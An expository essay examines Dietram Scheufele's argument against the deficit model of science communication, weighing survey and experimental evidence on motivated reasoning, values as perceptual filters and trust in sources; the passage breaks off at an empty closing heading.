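# Dietram Scheufele's argument that science communication is political communication

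## The deficit model and Scheufele's case against it

Science communication is the exchange of information and views about science, usually between scientists and non-scientists. Many practitioners have assumed that the public would support science more if it understood science better. Dietram Scheufele, who holds a chair in science communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is a prominent critic of this assumption. He argues that people judge new technologies mainly through their values and political identities, so more facts seldom settle a dispute. According to the European Science-Media Hub's profile of him, his consulting clients include Google's AI company DeepMind, a connection relevant to his arguments about AI.

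### Three claims in one model

Scheufele argues against the deficit model, the assumption that public scepticism about science comes from a lack of knowledge and that more information will reduce it. According to Siipi and Ahteensuu's *The Deficit Model and the Forgotten Moral Values*, critics in the social sciences coined the term in the 1980s to expose the assumptions behind a common policy of winning support for science by educating people.

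The deficit model holds that the public knows little about science, that this ignorance causes scepticism, and that information cures it. These claims should be assessed separately, because any one could be true while the others are false.

Surveys give some support to the claim that the public knows little. In the 1980s the political scientist Jon Miller proposed a measure of science literacy that added an understanding of science policy to familiarity with scientific facts and methods. By that measure, most American adults were scientifically illiterate. But a wrong answer on a quiz can reflect a person's commitments rather than ignorance. *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes a 2012 survey in which half the respondents were asked whether it was true that humans developed from earlier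 species of animals, and 48 percent answered "true". The other half were given the same statement preceded by "according to the theory of evolution", and 74 percent answered "true". Presumably most of that 26-point gap comes from people who know what the theory holds and do not accept it.

Attitudes to genetically modified crops are evidence against the claim that ignorance causes scepticism. In the late 1990s, Americans accepted these crops far more readily than Europeans did, although Europeans knew more about genetic modification. The comparison cannot show that knowledge has no effect, because the two continents differ in many other ways. Siipi and Ahteensuu conclude only that the deficit model overstates the role of ignorance.

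Providing information may not remove doubt even where ignorance caused it, because a person who distrusts the source of a correction will probably reject the correction too. But not every leaflet or lecture is an instance of deficit thinking. A doctor who explains a vaccine to a parent who asked about it, for example, is not assuming that ignorance explains the parent's politics. Peters, in *Beyond the deficit model*, complains that some of his colleagues use the deficit label as their worst insult and apply it to any one-way information.

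### Why scientists keep returning to it

The deficit model has survived decades of criticism from researchers. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) offered four explanations in *The lure of rationality*. Scientists are trained to change their minds when better evidence arrives, and they expect other people to do the same. Few graduate programmes in the sciences teach anything about communication or how citizens form opinions. Many scientists see the public as outsiders. The model also suits policymakers because it treats the problem as ignorance and the remedy as education. Schools already exist to provide that remedy and both American parties can support it, whereas no curriculum can reform a citizen's religion or ideology.

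The evidence for these explanations is uneven. The evidence for the one about training comes from Simis and colleagues, who surveyed scientists at a large American research university and found that those with a better opinion of the social sciences were less inclined to hold the deficit model, at least about nanotechnology. The association was weak. It was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and all the factors in the analysis together accounted for about 7 percent of the variation among scientists.

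When scientists were asked what came to mind at the words "the public", three quarters of their answers treated it as a group that didn't include them. About 18 percent of the coded answers were openly negative ("Most people are idiots", one respondent wrote), while 12 percent came from scientists who counted themselves as part of the public. Simis and colleagues expect the scientists who gave negative answers to hold the deficit model most firmly, which is plausible, but they infer this from the tone of the answers. They also point out that the obvious remedy, requiring social science courses so that scientists will drop the deficit model, is ironic because it too assumes that information changes attitudes.

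Meyer's *In science communication, why does the idea of a public deficit always return?* (2016) argues that for centuries people have understood science communication as a kind of teaching, whatever the occasion. Teaching needs a pupil who knows less, so this view leaves no room for the political kind of communication Scheufele has in mind, in which scientists and other citizens meet as equals with a shared responsibility.

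### The 2014 paper and its four premises

Scheufele made the case in a paper for the second Arthur M. Sackler colloquium on the science of science communication. The US National Academy of Sciences held the first in May 2012, after its leaders became worried that even clear accounts of careful research were not getting through. The organisers of the second asked social scientists to connect their controlled studies to the messy conditions of real-world communication, according to the academy's *The Science of Science Communication II* (2014).

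In *Science communication as political communication*, Scheufele starts from the claim that debates about science in modern societies often blur the line between the science and the political, moral and legal implications of using it. He attributes this to the professional norms of science and the complexity of modern research. Professional norms are the standards scientists hold one another to. Schug's list includes publishing methods and results, disclosing conflicts of interest, submitting work to peer scrutiny and producing something original. These norms govern what scientists owe other scientists, and they don't help a geneticist talk to a church group about embryos.

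In place of the deficit model Scheufele proposes an expanded model of science communication, which takes in the political setting where people encounter science. Communicators would then draw on what researchers already know about elections and public opinion. His stated aim is to make sure that the scientific community has a voice in the wider debate. Across this paper and his related work, the argument comes down to four premises:

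1. Disputes about new technologies raise questions that science cannot answer.
2. People read the same facts through their values.
3. Knowledge by itself explains little of what they think.
4. Communicators should therefore connect facts to the audience's values and engage the public in two-way discussion.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical and contradict the deficit model. If values change how a fact affects people's opinions, and knowledge explains little of what they think, then giving them more information will do little to change their opinions. Premise 1 is a different kind of claim, since it could be true even if every voter were an expert in genetics. Premise 4 is a conclusion and a recommendation rather than a premise. Nisbet and Scheufele had already called in 2009 for conversations with the public that respect differences in values and goals as well as in knowledge.

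### Questions that science cannot answer

Scheufele defended premise 1 at some length in an October 2015 talk to the Association for Politics and the Life Sciences. The published text, Scheufele (2018), in *(New) political interfaces in the life sciences*, begins with scientific subjects that had become political. These include embryonic stem cells (the actor Michael J. Fox made campaign advertisements about them), climate change, healthier school meals, synthetic biology and the labelling of genetically modified food.

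He explains the pattern partly by the kind of science involved. Nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science now overlap, so most adults learned little about the new fields at school, and even specialists can struggle to follow the work. A materials scientist who works on nanomaterials may not understand a soil scientist's research on whether the particles are toxic. Scheufele also thinks that applied science no longer moves slowly enough for people to see its effects on society before the next step. He borrows the term "post-normal science" for research of this kind, in which decisions carry high stakes and the social effects are uncertain. The new technologies also raise ethical and legal questions, such as whether anyone should create life in a laboratory, or whether the state should make companies label modified food. Scheufele calls these questions inherently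 political and says that only a political process can resolve them.

These reasons do not all support premise 1 equally well. Complexity makes science hard to follow, and speed means that some results are not in yet. Better explanation and more research could in principle remove both obstacles, so a defender of the deficit model could accept them. Such a defender could also accept another cause Scheufele mentions in the talk, the loss of newspaper science reporters who could turn twenty years of research into 300 words. If losing them does harm, then information must matter. Only the ethical and legal questions are clearly ones that science cannot answer, rather than ones it has not answered yet.

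Uncertainty raises a question of value, because someone has to decide how much risk to accept before the evidence is complete. Siipi and Ahteensuu, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, point out that science aims at truth and risk analysis at safety, so the two may set different standards of proof. An early sign of harm may be too weak to count as scientific knowledge but still be a sensible reason to delay a product. Further study of the product will not settle how strong a sign should be enough to justify a delay.

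Policy scholars call dilemmas of this type wicked problems. Science can inform them but not solve them, because they involve conflicting values. Berube (2018) traces the term to Churchman in 1967 and to Rittel and Webber in 1973, and defines it more loosely as a problem that is incomprehensible and resists solution. The conflict of values is what matters for premise 1, since many problems in physics also resist solution but don't divide people.

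A British experiment shows the difference in practice. In 2010 a UK research funder commissioned a project called SPICE to study whether a 20-kilometre pipe held up by a balloon could cool the planet by spraying reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere. The researchers first planned a small trial with a one-kilometre pipe and plain water. Two university ethics boards approved it on the grounds that it posed no danger to people, animals or the environment, but the press and campaigners reacted fiercely. At the Sackler colloquium, the psychologist Nick Pidgeon described two-day workshops his team had then held in three British cities, with ten members of the public in each. The team taught participants the science and the ethics before asking for their views. Very few wanted to forbid the trial, but most disliked the idea of ever using the technology because it meant interfering with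 nature on a planetary scale. Thirty people are too few to represent the country, but their main objection was to the technology's eventual use, whereas the ethics boards had judged the safety of spraying water.

### Human gene editing

CRISPR/Cas9 is a tool that lets researchers alter almost any stretch of DNA. The National Academies use it to illustrate three features of modern technologies that they credit to Scheufele's 2014 paper: great complexity, a rapid move from laboratory to application, and many moral and political implications. Edits to a human embryo can pass to all its descendants. In the 2015 talk, Scheufele singles out this kind of editing as a case with extremely high stakes and considerable uncertainty about economic, religious and moral side effects.

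Two parents who are certain to pass on a severe genetic disease might consider having an embryo edited. Researchers can establish in the laboratory whether the editing tool cuts the faulty gene at the right place, how often it also cuts elsewhere, whether every cell of the embryo carries the correction, and whether animals edited in the same way stay healthy for several generations. Some of those answers may take decades, but more and better measurement will help. However, measurement cannot settle whether parents may alter descendants who cannot consent, whether removing a disease differs morally from adding height, or whether a society should allow an edit that only the rich can buy.

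The safety of embryo editing is only partly a scientific question. Suppose that trials found a harmful unintended change in one out of five hundred edited embryos. That figure would be a scientific result, but whether it is low enough would depend on how bad the disease is, whether the parents could have a healthy child another way, and how much weight to give to people not yet born. Two citizens could both accept the figure and still vote differently without either being wrong about genetics.

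A geneticist therefore has special authority on the figure but none on the threshold. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, an article on the genome-editing debate, reviews arguments against relying on scientists as moral experts, including that scientists lack a political mandate. The two kinds of question are less distinct in practice than in theory, as Siipi and Ahteensuu concede about their own version of the distinction, because many beliefs are partly factual and partly moral. For example, the objection that modified crops are unnatural depends on a factual belief about how they differ from ordinary crops and a moral belief that the difference matters, and people dispute both.

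### Does "political" excuse being wrong?

One danger here is that anyone who is wrong about the facts can say the dispute is really about values and ask for a compromise. The legal scholar Dan Kahan gives reason to take this seriously. In *Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge—and Ignorance*, he observes that citizens often fail to agree even on facts for which the evidence is plentiful, clear and widely available, and asks how they could then deliberate intelligently about trade-offs between values.

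Scheufele himself invites the objection. Near the end of the 2015 talk he says that communication about climate change is "not about being right" but about finding a compromise across party lines, and that many citizens do not care whether climate change is real so long as the policies make sense to them for other reasons. This is a believable description of how coalitions form, since a farmer may welcome wind turbines for the rent. But it is too loose a rule for scientists, because the size of the warming determines how much a policy has to achieve, and a compromise that ignores the physics may cost a lot and achieve little.

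The best reply relies on premise 1 rather than on that remark. Saying that science cannot answer every question in a dispute implies that it can answer some, and people can be wrong about those. Science can establish whether the planet is warming and how accurately CRISPR cuts, but not how much to spend on slowing the warming or what rights descendants have. The National Academies hold that conflicts over values are central to most controversies about science, but that informing the public about the relevant evidence is still critical.

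Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, took much the same position at the Sackler colloquium. In her view, scientists are not responsible for making policy, but they can explain the consequences of acting and must correct errors, including their own. One of her examples was a 2013 Fox News headline that Arctic sea ice was up 60 percent. The ice had recovered from the previous year's record low, but the long-term trend, which the article cited, was steadily downward. Readers who took the headline to mean that the decline had ended would be mistaken, regardless of their views on carbon taxes.

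So premise 1 neither justifies nor explains factual error. Scheufele needs premise 2, the claim that values affect how people interpret the facts themselves, to explain why the citizens Kahan describes disagree about evidence they can all see.

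## How values change what people make of the same facts

Scheufele attributes disagreement over plain evidence to motivated reasoning, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits one's existing beliefs and less to evidence that does not. In the 2015 talk, he describes forcing a person to look at all of ten pieces of information. Two people who do this may still reach different conclusions.

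### How motivated reasoning works

Suppose that five of the ten pieces suggest that biofuels help the local economy and five suggest that they harm it. A supporter of biofuels easily accepts the favourable five because they agree with what she thinks, which is confirmation bias. She searches the unfavourable five for mistakes and discounts them when she finds any, which is disconfirmation bias. If she ends up counting each favourable piece twice and each unfavourable piece once, she gets ten to five in favour of biofuels. An opponent with the same habits gets ten to five against. Both will probably become more certain of their views, even though the evidence was evenly balanced.

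In his slides *Trusted Science in a Polarized, Uncertain World?*, Scheufele (2026) says the motive is to protect one's identity, and he still cites the 2014 paper on this point. Kahan (2015) gives a fuller account in *What is the "science of science communication"?*. People learn most of what they know about science from others who share their outlook, and they usually learn it correctly. But on a few questions, an opinion about the facts has become a sign of loyalty to a group, so accepting contrary evidence can feel like changing sides. Kahan compares this to students from rival colleges who watch the same film of a disputed refereeing decision and see it differently.

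This kind of loyalty often does little harm. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) point out in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* that a person can reject the Big Bang with few practical consequences. But it can also do serious harm, as when parents refuse to have a child vaccinated.

Selective exposure, a different process, means choosing sources that agree with one's views, so a person who watches only one channel may never see five of the ten pieces. It leaves people short of information, which defenders of the deficit model could still hope to fix by getting the information to them. Motivated reasoning weakens that hope or removes it. Scheufele mentions a proposal by Italian computer scientists for an algorithm that would send people news from the other political side. He doubts any company would adopt it, since it would drive users away, and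 adds that users who stayed would still discount what they disagreed with.

### The claim as an equation

Researchers usually test premise 2 by asking whether the effect of knowledge on an attitude depends on a person's values. The simplest version of the claim is:

attitude = *a* + *bK* + *cV* + *dKV*

Here *K* is a person's knowledge and *V* is a value, coded +1 for people in one group and −1 for people in the other. The starting level is *a*, and *c* is the effect of the value on someone who knows nothing about the subject. One more unit of knowledge changes the attitude by *b* + *d* in the first group and by *b* − *d* in the second. The deficit model predicts that *b* is positive and *d* is close to zero. When *d* is not zero, the value is a perceptual filter that changes how a given piece of information affects a person's attitude.

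An invented example shows the effect a filter can have. Knowledge is the number of right answers on a ten-question quiz, and support for a technology runs from 0 to 100, with *a* = 50, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 2. The two groups are the same size.

| Right answers | Support where *V* = +1 | Support where *V* = −1 | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| 5 | 65 | 35 | 50 |
| 10 | 75 | 25 | 50 |

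Each right answer raises support by two points in one group and lowers it by two in the other, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 50. This widening of the gap between political or religious groups' views on the same question is called polarization. Average support stays the same, so a researcher who ignored values would report that knowledge had no effect, even though it had a large effect on both groups.

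Knowledge can polarize people without lowering anyone's support. If *b* and *d* are both 1, each right answer still adds two points where *V* = +1 but changes nothing where *V* = −1. The gap grows from 10 points to 30, and average support rises from 50 to 60. A public information campaign would then be worth running, since it would raise support in one group without lowering it in the other. With the numbers in the table, it would lower support in one group as quickly as it raised it in the other. A nonzero *d* is consistent with both situations, so communicators need to check the results for each group separately.

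### What surveys have found

Values weakened the effect of knowledge on attitudes toward embryonic stem cell research but did not reverse it. In *Effects of value predispositions, mass media use, and knowledge on public attitudes*, Ho, Brossard and Scheufele (2008) used a national panel survey with three waves of interviews between 2002 and 2005. Values shaped attitudes most, and knowledge played a minor part. Knowledge had a weaker effect among conservatives, religious people and those less inclined to defer to scientists. Miller (2008), in *Scientific information largely ignored when forming opinions about stem cell research*, a University of Wisconsin press release about the study, adds that knowledge made no difference to the views of people who gave religion a strong role in their lives, but was associated with more positive views among the less religious. Scheufele says in the release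 that many highly religious people already knew a lot about the research.

Brossard, Scheufele and two co-authors reported a similar result for nanotechnology in *Religiosity as a perceptual filter* (2009). People who knew more about nanotechnology were more likely to support public funding for it, but only if they were less religious. Knowledge did not turn religious people against the technology in either study. Both results resemble the case where *b* and *d* are equal.

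The findings on biofuels come closer to a reversal. Cacciatore, Scheufele and colleagues (2016) found in *Public attitudes toward biofuels* that Democrats who paid more attention to political news viewed biofuels more favourably, while Republicans who did so viewed them less favourably. Scheufele uses the Wisconsin data to explain why Governor Scott Walker could cut subsidies for bioenergy research. People at the university were surprised that anyone would support a cut that hurt the state's economy, but Republicans who followed the news closely were less likely to think that biofuels helped the economy.

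But *K* in this study is attention to news, and Republicans and Democrats may well have followed different news. Scheufele concedes that the analysis does not separate selective exposure from motivated reasoning, but says that other analyses do and find the same effects. Cacciatore and colleagues also measured knowledge of biofuels directly, and found that people who knew more saw fewer benefits relative to the risks. This finding contradicts the deficit model even without considering values.

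Climate change is the best-known case. In 2016 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults nine science questions and counted seven or more right answers as high knowledge. Its chapter on the results, *Public knowledge about science has a limited tie to people’s beliefs*, reports that 49 percent of Democrats with low knowledge said human activity was warming the planet, compared with 71 percent with medium knowledge and 93 percent with high knowledge. Among Republicans, knowledge made no significant difference. The two parties did about equally well on the quiz, so a difference in science knowledge cannot explain the gap between them.

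Carter (2017), in *Unlike Democrats, Republicans' beliefs do not change significantly with different levels of science knowledge*, charts the shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought particular harms from climate change very likely. Among Republicans, the share fell from 33 percent at low science knowledge to 19 percent at high knowledge for one harm, rose from 17 to 29 percent for another, and hardly moved for a third. Because these differences have no consistent direction, it is fair to describe Republicans' views as flat. But only 22 percent of all adults had high knowledge, so the survey included few high-knowledge Republicans and could easily have missed a modest change.

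Republicans' views did vary with knowledge on other questions. Pew Research Center's *How much does science knowledge influence people's views on climate change* (2017) reports that, in the same survey, 37 percent of low-knowledge Republicans and 75 percent of high-knowledge Republicans wanted more nuclear power plants, while Democrats' views varied only modestly with knowledge. A general Republican resistance to science would not produce that result. Republicans who knew more science were also more likely to say that political leanings influence what climate scientists find.

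Kahan reports a sharper split on climate than Pew does. In a national sample of 1,540, people with the best understanding of science were on average no more worried about global warming than people with the worst, but they were the most divided, so concern must have fallen on one side as understanding rose. Drummond and Fischhoff's summary of earlier research confirms that conservatives with higher science literacy were less concerned and liberals more so. Kahan measured reasoning skill as well as factual knowledge, and he asked about risk, while Pew asked about causes and particular harms. These differences may explain why Kahan found a decline where Pew found no change.

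Drummond and Fischhoff looked at six issues in the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults. For each issue, they estimated how the link between science literacy and agreement with scientists changed with each step toward the conservative end of a political scale. That change corresponds to *d* in the equation, with a scale in place of two groups. A negative figure means that agreement rose less with literacy among conservatives than among liberals, or fell among conservatives.

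| Issue | Respondents | Change in the effect of science literacy per step toward conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell funding | 985 | −0.031 |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | −0.037 |
| Climate change | 141 | −0.095 |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | −0.022 (not significant) |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | 0.039 (not significant) |
| Genetically modified food | 835 | 0.002 (not significant) |

The stem cell and climate figures can't be compared in size with the other four because they are on a different scale. On stem cells, the interaction accounted for about 2 percent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, which is small. The climate figure is nearly 10 percent, but it comes from only 141 people.

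On both of those issues, science literacy had almost no effect on average, which suggests that higher scores went with more agreement among liberals and less among conservatives, as in the invented table. On evolution, however, higher scores went with more acceptance on average, and this effect would disappear only about three steps to the conservative side of the middle.

The findings on nanotechnology do not all fit the idea of religion as a filter. Drummond and Fischhoff found that religious fundamentalists were less positive about it than others, but that this gap did not change with knowledge of science or of nanotechnology itself. Brossard and her co-authors asked about funding and measured religion differently, so both results can be right. At best, though, the filter appears with only some questions.

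Neither politics nor religion made a difference on genetically modified food, despite years of public controversy. Kahan thinks this is normal. He lists artificial sweeteners, medical X-rays and the magnetic fields around power lines among the many risks that do not divide Americans by politics, and estimates that such issues outnumber the divisive ones by orders of magnitude. People do not understand these subjects any better than the divisive ones. About half of Americans wrongly believe that antibiotics kill viruses, but they still go to the doctor and take what she prescribes.

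Scheufele was therefore overstating premise 2 when he told his audience in 2015 that "everything will be filtered in some way, shape, or form". His 2026 slides are closer to the evidence. In them he quotes a study by Pfänder, Kerzreho and Mercier in which Americans accepted the scientific consensus on basic science questions 95 percent of the time, and even believers in a flat Earth did so 87 percent of the time.

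A value can also exist for years before it affects opinion on a technology. Nisbet and Markowitz (2014), in *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, review surveys from 2001 to 2003 in which party identity had no significant effect on support for stem cell funding once researchers controlled for religion and other factors. Party identity became a substantial predictor only after the 2004 presidential campaign, in which the candidates took opposite sides, so some voters may simply have followed their leaders.

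### What experiments add

Researchers can seldom tell from a survey whether two well-informed people weighed the same evidence differently or had seen different evidence. In an experiment, they can control what everyone reads. In the 2015 talk, Scheufele describes three experiments by his group, all on nanotechnology, but none is a clean test of motivated reasoning.

The best-known experiment found what Scheufele and his colleagues call the "nasty effect". They showed a nationally representative sample the same blog post about nanosilver, a material that kills bacteria but may carry risks for people and the environment. Below the post, some participants saw polite reader comments, and others saw comments that made the same arguments but added swearing and personal insults. People who saw the insults thought the post itself was more biased. Among them, those who already liked nanotechnology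 became more positive about it, and those who had worried about it became more negative. Scheufele says the group replicated the result with further national samples. *Popular Science* magazine cited the study when it closed its comments section.

Everyone read the same post, so selective exposure cannot explain the result. But the experimenters varied the tone of the comments, not whether the evidence suited the reader. Insults may have made people defend their side by weighing the post unevenly, or they may have made people angry and more extreme without any weighing. The split was also between people with different earlier opinions of nanotechnology, which are not values in the sense of lasting commitments such as religion or ideology.

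In another experiment, participants read a post about nanosilver in food and then had to find out more before answering questions. They could choose among sources that included Fox News, MSNBC and Canadian broadcasting. Conservatives clicked on Fox first and liberals on MSNBC, although nanosilver was not a partisan issue. Scheufele says this illustrates both selective exposure and motivated reasoning, but by his own definitions it illustrates only selective exposure, because the finding is about which source people picked, not how they interpreted its contents.

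The third experiment, by Xenos and co-authors (2011), looked at ways to reduce selective exposure. The researchers told some students that they would discuss nanotechnology after the session, though no discussion took place. Some were told their partners would disagree with them, some that their partners would agree, and some nothing about their partners' views. A control group expected no discussion. All the students could browse a closed collection of general news, science and medical articles, and opinion pieces for and against nanotechnology. Those who expected disagreement opened the opinion pieces most often.

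Scheufele's explanation is that people do not want to look uninformed, so they read both sides and think harder about them. He admits that the researchers had not collected the data to test this. The result is encouraging, but people can open an article without considering it fairly. A student who expects an argument has a good reason to read the other side's case to rebut it, and the reading would then supply better material for disconfirmation bias.

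Kahan and two colleagues tested this more directly by asking 1,336 American adults whether particular scientists were experts whose views an ordinary citizen should take into account on climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. All the scientists had degrees and posts at prestigious universities. For each scientist, half the participants read an excerpt that called the risk high, and the other half read one that called it low. Participants were much more likely to accept the scientist as an expert when the excerpt agreed with the prevailing view in their own cultural group. The scientist's credentials were the same in both versions, so participants must have judged the scientist's expertise by the conclusion. That could be motivated reasoning, but a person who believes that buried nuclear waste is dangerous also has an ordinary reason to doubt someone who calls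 it safe.

Another of Kahan's experiments helps to separate these explanations because it changed what the evidence might mean for a person's identity without changing the evidence. American and British participants assessed the same valid evidence of global warming. Those who had first read about limits on carbon emissions were more polarized over it than a control group. Polarization faded among those who had first read about plans to study geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate. These plans are not evidence that the planet is warming, so they gave sceptics no factual reason to change their minds. Kahan argues that geoengineering appeals to people who admire human ingenuity and distrust limits on industry, and that reading about it let them accept the evidence without giving up either attitude.

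## How much knowledge matters after all

In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (July 2026), Scheufele called the deficit model "thoroughly discredited by decades of empirical work on motivated reasoning" and said that the real issue is acting on knowledge rather than having it.

This verdict could mean the strong thesis that facts do not matter, so people keep much the same opinions about science whatever they learn, or the weak thesis that facts alone seldom settle a dispute about values. The weak thesis allows that information changes many beliefs, including some that bear on political disputes. Premise 3, that knowledge by itself explains little of what people think, falls between the two, and how close it is to either depends on how little "little" means.

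### The average link between knowledge and attitudes

In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), Allum, Sturgis and colleagues gathered raw data from 193 nationally representative surveys in 40 countries, mostly conducted between 1989 and 2004. In each survey, they estimated how attitudes to science varied with scores on a factual quiz, after controlling for age, gender and education, which gave them 499 estimates to combine.

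The average was 0.08, meaning that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz had attitudes 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. If the whole link is causal, raising an average person's knowledge to the level of the top sixth of the public would move her from the 50th percentile of support for science to about the 53rd, a small gain for a lot of education. But the link varied little between countries and did not weaken over the years. It remained even when the researchers added 200 invented estimates of zero to the real ones, which lowered the average to 0.05. The United States was the only country where the link was clearly stronger than the statistical model predicted, although the American surveys stop in 2001.

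The average also hides large differences between subjects. The link between general scientific knowledge and attitudes was 0.14 for science in general, roughly zero for genetically modified food, and slightly negative for environmental science. When the quiz covered biology and genetics, the link with attitudes to modified food rose to about 0.07. A question about whether ordinary tomatoes contain genes is more relevant to modified food than one about whether lasers focus sound waves. Studies that use only a general quiz may therefore miss part of the effect of relevant knowledge.

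The National Academies cite this work in their 2017 report, under a heading about debunking the deficit model. Scheufele was vice chair for that report, according to the editors' biographies for Kahan, Scheufele and Jamieson's *Oxford Handbook of the Science of Science Communication*. The report concludes that once researchers allow for people's backgrounds, values and cues from the media, the link between knowledge and attitudes is weakly positive, nonexistent or negative.

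That is a poor description of the study by Allum and colleagues, who did not control for values or media use. Their zero and negative results came from correlating general scientific knowledge with attitudes toward particular subjects. The committee's conclusion may still be right, because it also cites studies that did measure values, including the stem cell study by Ho, Brossard and Scheufele. An average correlation of 0.08 could also hide a perceptual filter, which Allum and colleagues did not look for.

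### Knowledge against ideology

In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres complain that researchers have drawn general conclusions about politics and science from a few notorious issues, and they quote a 2014 sentence of Scheufele's as an example. To test the conclusion on more issues, they asked two online samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) how much they agreed with 17 statements on subjects including global warming, vaccines, nuclear power, the gender wage gap and homeopathy. A separate group had rated all 17 as politically divisive. Participants also answered a 12-question science quiz that avoided these subjects.

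The table gives the correlation between each characteristic and holding the belief that the researchers classed as pro-science. The first figure in each cell is for the smaller sample and the second for the larger.

| Beliefs | Science knowledge | Conservative ideology | Religiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming, evolution, the Big Bang, ambiguity of biological sex | 0.18 / 0.20 | −0.46 / −0.32 | −0.44 / −0.35 |
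| The other 13 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.13 / 0.03 | −0.23 / −0.27 |
| All 17 | 0.36 / 0.37 | −0.14 / −0.15 | −0.44 / −0.44 |

Ideology predicted beliefs better than knowledge did on the first four issues, but knowledge was the better predictor on the other 13 taken together. Pennycook and colleagues conclude that educators and policymakers should focus on basic science and critical thinking rather than on ideology.

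But combining the 13 makes ideology look weaker than it is. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to hold the pro-science belief about nuclear power and less likely to hold it about vaccines, so the two effects partly cancel out in the total. On the wage gap, ideology correlated with the belief at 0.32 and 0.14 in the two samples, while knowledge correlated at 0.04 in both. The vaccine results support the critics more, since knowledge predicted beliefs about vaccine safety more strongly than ideology did in both samples.

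The last column matters more for Scheufele's argument because religion is one of the values he has in mind, and religiosity was a stronger predictor than knowledge across all 17 issues. Pennycook and colleagues say they tested political motives, not religious ones. Their results are good evidence that party politics affects fewer scientific beliefs than many researchers assumed, but they do not show that knowledge matters more than values.

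They also tested a prediction of Kahan's theory. If people use their reasoning to defend their group, the best reasoners in each party should be the furthest apart, with better reasoners more likely to believe the science in one party and less likely to in the other. This happened on none of the 17 issues in the first sample and on three in the second (global warming, evolution and the Big Bang). Across all 68 tests (17 issues, two parties and two samples), better reasoners were more likely to hold the pro-science belief in 40 and less likely in only six.

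This fits Kahan's own view that polarized scientific issues are exceptions. It also means communicators should find out whether an issue is polarized before assuming that information will fail.

Two further experiments, with 808 and 911 participants, used arguments for and against human-caused climate change. Under ordinary instructions, better reasoners divided more sharply along party lines, as Kahan would expect. The researchers told half the participants to read the arguments "through a political lens", which should have widened the division, but among the better reasoners it seemed to shrink, though the evidence for this was weak in the first experiment. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have made people notice a bias and suppress it. If so, we can learn little from the result about how they read when nobody mentions politics.

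### Knowledge and the acceptance of evolution

Evolution should be a hard case for the critics, since the theory conflicts with many people's religion. In *No Missing Link*, Weisberg and colleagues (2018) suspected that earlier researchers had found little effect of knowledge because they had measured it badly. They wrote a new test of evolutionary theory and gave it to 1,100 American adults chosen to match the population. The questions were about what scientists think, so a creationist who understood the theory could get full marks. The researchers then asked how plants and animals came to exist, offering four answers that ranged from creation in their present form to natural processes without God.

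Creationists averaged 11.8 points out of 26 on the knowledge test, and people who chose natural processes alone averaged 15.2. Knowledge still predicted acceptance of evolution after the researchers controlled for religiosity, political ideology, age, gender and education. For a person of average religiosity, scoring ten points higher went with about five times the odds of accepting that evolution ran without God's continuing guidance. Adding the test scores modestly improved the model's fit, from 0.38 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

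As in the stem cell and nanotechnology studies, religion acted as a filter that weakened the link between knowledge and acceptance without reversing it. Among people one standard deviation more religious than average, scoring ten points higher on knowledge was associated with only a little over twice the odds of acceptance. But people who knew more were more accepting at every level of religiosity and in every ideological group.

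Among the most religious people who understood evolution well, 79 percent reconciled the theory with belief in God by saying that God had set up natural processes which then continued on their own. Only 24 percent of the whole public said the same. A survey that offered only creation or evolution without God would have had no answer that fit their view.

Since this was a single survey, it cannot show that learning about evolution made anyone accept it. People who already accept the theory may be more willing to study it. Weisberg and colleagues cite some classroom studies in which teaching increased acceptance and others in which it did not. Asking about plants and animals may also have made acceptance easier, because a question about humans touches religious belief more directly.

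### Motivated reasoning or distrust

Scheufele says that work on motivated reasoning has discredited the deficit model. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, the political scientists Druckman and McGrath (2018) doubt that this work shows as much as its authors think. They argue that people who want to be accurate but trust different sources will often behave just like motivated reasoners.

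Their argument uses Bayesian updating, a standard account of how a person should combine an existing belief with new evidence. In a simple version, the new estimate is a weighted average:

new estimate = (*p* × old estimate + *r* × reported figure) / (*p* + *r*)

Here *p* is the person's confidence in her old estimate and *r* is her confidence in the report. Suppose two people both want the truth, both think humans have caused 40 percent of recent warming, and both read a report that puts the figure at 100 percent. One trusts the report three times as much as her old estimate, so she moves to 85 percent. The other trusts his old estimate nine times as much as the report, so he moves only to 46 percent, which leaves them 39 points apart.

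A motivated reasoner would also have changed his beliefs very little, but he would have discounted the report because he disliked its conclusion, whereas the distrustful reader would have doubted that source whatever it concluded. Researchers who record only people's beliefs before and after reading the report cannot tell these two readers apart.

Druckman and McGrath apply this to an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans but not knowledgeable ones. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been protecting a belief, or they may have had less faith in climate scientists from the start. Even when a message backfires, motivated reasoning need not be the cause, because people who think a speaker is well informed but hostile to their interests have some reason to do the opposite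 of what the speaker advises.

Kahan's geoengineering experiment is harder to explain this way, because he made sceptics more open to evidence of warming without changing the evidence. But reading about technological remedies might have made climate scientists seem more trustworthy to people who dislike regulation, so the experiment does not quite rule out the alternative explanation.

The deficit model still fails, since a leaflet from a distrusted agency won't work whether people are protecting an identity or simply distrust the source. In the first case, the communicator has to make the facts less threatening, while in the second, the same facts from someone people trust might be enough.

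### When information changes minds

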